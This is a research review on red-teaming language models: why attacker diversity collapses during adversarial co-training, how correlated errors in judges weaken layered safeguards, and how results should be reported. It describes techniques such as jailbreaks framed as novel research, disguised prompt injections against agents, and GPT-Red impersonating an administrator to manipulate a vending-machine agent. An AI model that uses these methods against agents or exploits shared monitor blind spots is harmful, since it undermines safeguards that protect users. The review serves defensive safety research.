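| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | Training with half the learning rate | Attacks still narrowed when every update was small |
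| ADR mistakes longer attacks for more similar ones | Attacks of similar length compared | Length explains part of the decline |

A new attack was 10–15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack on the same request in the previous batch had succeeded rather than failed. This advantage was about the same against the fixed defender. It also did not noticeably shrink after a defender update, although each update trained the defender for only about 12 steps.

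Training can build on this advantage. In the first study's runs, the successful attacks were already more alike than the full set of attacks at the first update, when the attacker was still untrained. Rewarding only the successes would then make the attacker write more attacks like them, so the next batch would start from a narrower range.

By the end of co-training, 83–88% of the attacks in each batch began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, these attacks succeeded 62% of the time, while attacks with other openings succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had therefore largely stopped using alternatives that worked about half the time. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a ten-point difference in success rate greatly changes how often each of two strategies is used.

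The advantages show how this may have happened. Midway through co-training, attacks with the common opening had a positive average advantage. Later their average was close to zero, while the average for attacks with other openings was clearly negative. This is partly because the advantages in each group add up to zero. Once nearly all the attacks share an opening, their average must be close to zero, but the few that differ can still have a strongly negative average.

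The study ran each version only once, with the same random seed. This matters most for the comparison after 12 updates. The co-trained and fixed-defender versions used identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 after two attacker updates. The fixed-defender run also began with two unusually large updates, which may have made its attacks narrow sooner. With the three earlier runs included, the four ordinary co-training runs had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.891 after 12 updates. The fixed-defender result of 0.496 is well below all of them, but the gap is only 0.27 from their average, compared with 0.395 from the single run in the table. Attacks therefore probably do narrow earlier against a fixed defender, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

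One classifier judged every attack, and one encoder measured every distance. If the classifier wrongly counts a certain style of attack as successful, the attacker will learn that style, and the result will look like a weakness in the defender. Tava did not have people check the classifier's decisions. The analyses of the six causes and everything after update 12 were exploratory.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can narrow an attacker's range, because they compare each trained attacker with its own untrained version. The explanation of how it does so is still an inference. Tava did not change the reward or measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more probable. In the three earlier runs, a strategy that was over-represented among the successes was hardly more likely to become common in the next batch, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15. The correlations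 were higher in the three later runs, at 0.30 to 0.65.

The effect of the attacker's prior is also inferred, and ADR cannot measure it. An attacker that wrote 16 nearly identical attacks before training and 16 nearly identical ones afterwards would have an ADR of about 1. Testing the prior's effect would require giving the same reinforcement learning to attackers with different starting points, such as a base model and its post-trained version.

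### An attacker that became more diverse

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that co-training the attacker and defender made attacks more varied. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes their method, Self-RedTeam, which they first released in June 2025. A single model plays both roles. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request, writes out reasoning that the defender cannot see, and then rewrites the request to mislead the defender. It earns one reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and another if a harmful request stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless after the rewrite.

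The researchers compared trained attackers with their starting model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. Diversity, again measured with an encoder, rose 4.1%, from 0.832 to 0.866. They also measured the starting model's perplexity on the attacks, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. It was 8.62 for the starting model's own attacks, 20.00 for the trained attacker's, and 24.74 when training also included ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The paper's main text attributes the 8.62 to an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but the detailed results list it as the starting model's.

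Higher perplexity shows that the trained attacker writes things its starting model would rarely write, which is evidence that training can move an attacker away from its prior. But the attacks could still be alike, since an attacker that repeated one very unusual sentence would have high perplexity and no diversity. The claim that the attacks became more diverse than the starting model's therefore depends on the 4.1% rise, for which Liu and colleagues give no margin of error.

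The researchers also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and comparing it with the Self-RedTeam attacker gave stronger evidence that an adapting defender matters. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 strategies. The attacker with a fixed defender used one strategy in 86.3% of its attacks, while no strategy accounted for more than 29.8% of the Self-RedTeam attacker's. They also calculated an effective number of strategies, 2^H, where H is the entropy of each distribution. This is the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy, and it was 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed defender and 4.6 for Self-RedTeam.

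The two groups therefore agree that attacks become less diverse against a fixed defender. They disagree about what happens during co-training, and they trained the attacker and measured diversity in different ways.

| | Tava | Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in training | The same 96 for every update | Each request used once |
| Defender | A separate model, updated after every two attacker updates | The same model as the attacker, updated at every step |
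| Attacker's reasoning | Writes the attack directly | Reasons privately first |
| Reward | Success only | Success, the right format, and keeping the request's character |
| Main diversity measure | Attacks on the same request | Attacks across a set of requests |

The two measures could give opposite results for the same attacker. An attacker might always write the same attack for a given request but adapt it closely to each new request. Its ADR would be zero, because its attacks on any one request are identical, but its diversity across requests could be high.

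However, this probably does not explain the disagreement. Tava also used a measure closer to that of Liu and colleagues, the distance between attacks on different requests. This distance fell by 41% during co-training, from 0.232 to 0.136, so the attacks still became much more alike. The two groups used different encoders, which may account for some of the remaining difference, since an encoder's similarity score is an imperfect guide to whether two texts share an idea. The choice of measure can matter. When Tava compared attacks by their overlapping three-word phrases, the results barely changed during training, because attacks on the same request had shared few such phrases from the start.

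The training setups seem a better explanation. Tava's attacker had no reasoning step in which to consider different approaches. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning but kept the co-training, the attacks were less diverse than in any other version they compared, including the one with a fixed defender. Co-training alone did not keep attacks varied in their experiments either.

The defender's strength may also matter. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, so a repeated attack would eventually stop earning rewards. Tava's defender learned much less between attacker updates. Near the end of co-training, 57–65% of the attacks in each batch still succeeded against the current defender, and training puts little pressure on an attacker to change an approach that keeps succeeding. New requests probably matter less, because the Self-RedTeam attacker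 with a fixed defender also received varied requests and still settled on one strategy.

Alternatively, Self-RedTeam may have stopped before its attacks narrowed. In Tava's second study, the co-trained attacker's ADR was above 1 from the third update to the ninth, peaking at 1.138, and fell only later. Liu and colleagues ended training after 200 steps and found that diversity remained high until then. The training steps in the two studies are too different to match one to one, so running Self-RedTeam for longer would be the simplest test of whether its diversity lasts.

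## How does a narrow range of attacks weaken defences, and what widens it?

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by attacking it and then training it on the attacks that worked. In a simple version, a developer collects successful jailbreaks, pairs each one with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Co-training does this repeatedly with an attacker model that keeps learning too. In both cases the defender learns only from the attacks it meets:

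failure rate in training = Σ (share of attacks using strategy s × failure rate against s)

Suppose a defender fails against half of all attacks, and the attacker uses strategy A 90% of the time, uses strategy B 10% of the time, and never uses strategy C.

| Stage | Fails against A | Fails against B | Fails against C | Failure rate in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
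| After learning to resist A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| After learning to resist B too | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

At the last stage, training has nothing left to correct, but attackers who use C still succeed half the time. Real defenders usually do better, because learning to resist one strategy can help against similar ones.

That help can be limited even when the new attack has the same goal as the old one. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote by hand 48 prompt injections from AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents. The originals directly told the agent to make a harmful tool call. The rewrites kept the goal, the tool and the position in the input, but made the harmful call look like part of the user's task and put several reasonable steps before it. The table shows the share of the 48 attacks that worked against three existing defences.

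| Defence | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |

The experimenters designed the rewrites to be hard to notice, so these figures don't measure how often real attackers would succeed. But the figures suggest that the defences had relied partly on obvious signs of an attack.

### A defender trained against a narrow attacker

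*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, the co-training method in which the Microsoft researchers noticed the loss of diversity that Tava later measured. They first trained the attacker alone, then updated attacker and defender in turn, ten steps at a time. Half of the defender's training requests were harmless, so it could not score well by refusing everything. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer, and includes results for AdvGame, a rival co-training method.

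| Test | Untrained defender | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

After training against the 14B attacker, the defender let through 4.7% of HarmBench attacks but 24.0% of Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. These jailbreaks already worked about twice as often as HarmBench attacks before training, which explains part of the gap. But training also cut their success rate by only 39%, compared with 75% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The defender had evidently learned something general, but it was less effective against Do-Anything-Now. Three shorter training runs averaged 22.9% on this set, so the result was not peculiar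 to one run.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that narrow attacks may be the cause. Their attacker almost always presented a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel, but they did not test this explanation by training a defender against more varied attacks. AdvGame's 10.3% shows that a defender of this size can learn to resist more of these jailbreaks, but AdvGame also uses a different training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more varied attacks. The attacker's strength matters too, since the 14B attacker produced a safer defender than the 7B attacker on all four tests. The safer defender also complied with fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 88.8% compared with 99.2% before training.

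Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a strong attacker, because it makes the model willing to attack without teaching it what works against a particular defender. In single-message attacks on GPT-4.1, an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 33.0% of HarmBench requests, a version with its refusals removed on 25.5%, and the version trained with AdvGRPO on 79.5%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping the attacker's choice of tokens unpredictable. One gave the attacker a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens of an attack. The other, OPEFO, adjusted each training update to keep entropy steady. These are the results after 200 training steps:

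| | No fix | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average distance between attacks on the same request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised token entropy by more than half but made the attacks only slightly more diverse, and it lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. The attacker now used documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but it still placed every request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent.

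The entropy of an attack has two parts:

entropy of the text = entropy of the strategy + average entropy of the wording within a strategy

An attacker that always uses a fictional setting but chooses evenly among 16 openings has 4 bits of entropy in its openings and none in its strategy. It can therefore earn a bonus for token entropy just by learning more openings.

### Do defences have the same blind spots?

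A defender's gaps would matter less if another safeguard covered them. Suppose two classifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss the same attack is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second classifier catches less than half of the attacks the first one missed.

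Judges and safety classifiers probably share some errors, because many are language models pre-trained on similar text, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%, although that baseline is too low if some wrong answers are more tempting. In a separate set of 349 models, errors were more alike when two models shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for these factors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also shared some confident mistakes, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

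When one model judges another's answers, mistakes they share can bias its marks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

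These experiments used exam questions and, in part of the work by Kim and colleagues, job applications, so applying their results to attacks is an inference. If the same pattern holds for attacks, it could distort co-training. GPT-4.1 scored the answers during AdvGRPO's training, so if it mistook a harmful answer for a safe one, the attacker would get little reward for finding that weakness and the defender would get a reward for keeping it. One red-teaming result suggests otherwise. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) generally got better attackers when the target judged its own answers than when a fixed Qwen3-8B judged them.

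A guard model may also inherit unwanted behaviour from the model it was built on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes two guard models that answered harmful requests instead of classifying them, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The paper hypothesises that the models fell back on their earlier training as general assistants.

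Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured overlap between seven actual safeguards by putting them, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak safety training. They used an automated search to attack each version with 100 harmful requests, in three runs. As a baseline, they attacked the unprotected model repeatedly. The results of two such runs had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above this baseline, so the experiment gave no evidence of shared blind spots beyond what the differences between requests would explain.

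However, five of the seven safeguards hardly worked. Attacks succeeded 72–75% of the time against them and 74% of the time with no safeguard. Defences that block almost nothing will fail on much the same requests as an unprotected model, whatever their design. Only one of the seven was a language model trained as a safety classifier, so the experiment could not compare such classifiers with each other. A more direct test would give the same attacks to several classifiers, some built on the same base model and some on different ones, and compare which ones each misses.

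### Rewarding and storing different attacks

Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, trained Qwen3-8B to attack towards any goal described in words, such as getting a model to write malware. Another model suggested specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request, and each prompt to the attacker combined an example with a disguise. Training raised the best attacker's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on familiar goals and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new ones. Its successful attacks were still slightly less varied on average than the untrained model's, so supplying different disguises did not fully prevent narrowing.

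The researchers then added a reward for attacks that differed from a stored set of the untrained model's attacks. In one set-up, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on new ones, and its attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. But with the settings that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded, even on familiar goals. The researchers weighted the diversity and success rewards equally, and a different balance might have prevented the collapse.

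An attacker can also exploit this kind of reward by repeating one unusual attack, which earns a high diversity reward every time because it is far from everything in the stored set. Comparing each attack with the attacker's other recent attacks would prevent this. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose such a reward, based on strategies instead of wording, but have not tested it.

Rainbow Teaming, an earlier approach that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for attacks and stores a varied collection of them in a grid. One axis can be the type of harm and the other the style of attack. A language model changes an existing attack to fit a chosen cell, and the new version replaces the attack in that cell if a judge rates it more effective. A moderately successful attack can therefore stay in the grid if it is the best of its kind, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning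 might drop it for a slightly better strategy.

The grid guarantees variety only along the axes its designers choose. A strategy that fits none of the listed styles has no cell, and the model that rewrites the attacks still tends to favour some kinds of attack over others. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, acknowledge that such methods improve coverage but argue that they can still concentrate on weaknesses that are easy to find.

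### Making old attacks stop working

In Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, an attacker model searches for prompts that draw harmful answers from a target model. The researchers periodically train the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then reset the attacker to its starting weights and let it search again.

The earlier worked example shows why this could help. Training with β = 0.1 left strategy A ten times as common as strategy B, although both were equally successful. Suppose the target learns to refuse A, so that A gets no reward, and the attacker starts again from its original probabilities of 20% for A and 2% for B. B's weight is then 0.02 × e^10, or about 440, and everything else has a combined weight of 0.98, so B rises to 99.8% of attacks. Each round's attacks can still be narrow, but together the rounds cover more strategies.

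Yun and colleagues tested this with small models. They added Active Attacks to an existing method based on GFlowNets, which train a model to sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best one. They then trained one target model on each method's prompts and attacked each target with the other method's prompts. Prompts from Active Attacks got past the target trained on the older method's prompts 31.28% of the time, while the older method's prompts got past the target trained on Active Attacks prompts 0.07% of the time. These rates come from different attackers and different targets, although the abstract presents them as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%. Active Attacks added only about 6% to the training time.

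The prompts that Active Attacks found using a 1.5-billion-parameter target also helped protect much larger models. Llama 3.3 70B resisted 99.3% of test attacks after training on them, compared with 70.5% after training on the older method's prompts. The researchers checked that a smaller retrained model kept its general abilities, but those tests would not show whether it had started refusing harmless requests.

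In Tava's experiments, the attacks became less varied even though the defender kept changing. However, the defender learned little between updates, and Tava did not reset the attacker.

CoDeL, proposed by Yang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to prompt injection. A language model searches a tree of possible attacks, choosing when to inject text, which method to use and how to word the injection. The search favours attacks that succeed and that the agent is slow to act on, since these are harder to notice. After each round, the agent trains on the attacks that succeeded, with separate rewards for resisting the injection and for making progress on the user's task.

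The researchers then froze each side in turn:

| What changed during training | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks appears to do best only because it learned to resist those particular attacks. In the same AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against it and 4.2% of the time against a defender trained with CoDeL. This supports training against attacks that change. The full defender also did better than three existing defences against two sets of attacks that adapt to their target, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time against it.

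Yang and colleagues do not report a measure of attack diversity for these experiments, so it is unclear whether CoDeL's attacks helped because they were more varied or because they were harder to notice. When they stopped rewarding delayed attacks, the attacker's final success rate against a frozen defender fell from 66.2% to 51.0%, so subtlety explains at least part of the attacker's strength.

### GPT-Red

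OpenAI has used co-training on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that they built from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. It learned mainly to carry out prompt injections, through exercises with five steps:

1. The software chooses a defender and an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code.
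2. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside server, and a place where it may write, such as one search result.
3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft.
4. It submits a final version, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the exercise.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

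Wallace and colleagues call this self-play, although the attacker and the defenders are separate models. GPT-Red's early attacks were simple commands for the defender to ignore its instructions. Later attacks imitated the defender's reasoning, a technique that Ye and colleagues discovered independently.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. Suppose there are nine defenders, and an attack aimed at one of them works 90% of the time on that defender and 10% of the time on each of the others. An attacker that always repeats this attack succeeds on average

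(0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 9 ≈ 19%

of the time. If it works out which defender it faces and chooses a suitable attack, it can succeed 90% of the time. With only one defender, repeating the same attack would already achieve 90%.

To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. Earlier experiments had linked a fixed defender with narrow attacks. This result suggests that several different defenders can preserve some variety even if none of them changes, but the experiment did not measure how varied the attacks on any one defender were. The researchers say that GPT-Red's attacks are also diverse within a single environment, but they base this on reading the attacks rather than measuring their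 diversity.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker even outside its training exercises. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection contest and had models write new attacks against GPT-5.1 to replace the human-written ones. With one attempt and no chance to test its attacks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants. It did better when it could try its attacks on the defender first, but GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did under either condition. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. By posing as a trusted administrator, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

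OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. These are the main results:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Recorded attacks by the human contestants | None succeeded |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, and GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |

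The under-4% result is impressive because GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6, and the scenarios were not part of training. But GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might succeed more often. The human attackers worked differently, but they wrote their attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The lower figures in the third row are a warning about unfamiliar attacks, although scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some of those tests. A new contest in which people attack GPT-5.6 directly would be a stronger test.

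Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than human red teamers in every way, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The exercise sets GPT-Red's goal and where it can write, but a person can question the exercise itself, for example by noticing that an agent also reads file names that nobody thought to test. Because people are slower and more expensive, it makes sense for them to look for new kinds of attack and for a model to produce many variants of each. GPT-Red seems suited to this, since the researchers found it easy to steer with a few examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources to a defender's training, which could help even if the attacker model stays narrow.

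### Reporting diversity alongside success

A success rate alone can make a narrow attacker look more useful than a varied one. For example, if two attackers each write 1,000 attacks, one might succeed 800 times with a single strategy, while the other succeeds 400 times with eight strategies, 50 times each. The first has twice the success rate, but the second reveals eight weaknesses instead of one. A red-teaming report should state how many strategies succeeded and how often each one did. It should measure variety only among successful attacks, because an attacker can easily produce a wide variety of failures.

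Some measures of diversity can make a narrow range of attacks look broad. In the AdvGRPO experiments, the entropy bonus cut a standard measure of overlapping wording from 0.42 to 0.30, although the strategies stayed much the same. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could score as diverse even on a measure based on meaning when most of them concerned the same few kinds of harm. They therefore sort prompts into categories and calculate the share of pairs that span two categories. This share is 0 if every prompt is in one category and about 0.75 if the prompts are spread evenly over four. But their categories describe the harm requested, such as violence or invasion of privacy, so an attacker could cover all of them with one trick. A report needs separate labels for the harm and the strategy, and people should check a sample of both.

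Reports should also give the same figures for the untrained attacker, as ADR does, and distinguish variety among attacks on the same request from variety across requests.

An average over several tests can hide a serious gap in a defence. AdvGRPO's best defender averaged 12.9% on the four safety tests but 24.0% on online jailbreaks. The source of the attacks can matter just as much. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the guard model let through 3% of attacks from the automated search but 19% from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though the language model had only about a thirtieth of the search budget. Developers should therefore report results separately for each source of attacks, with the number of tries allowed and the share of harmless requests refused. At least one source should be independent of the attacker used in training.
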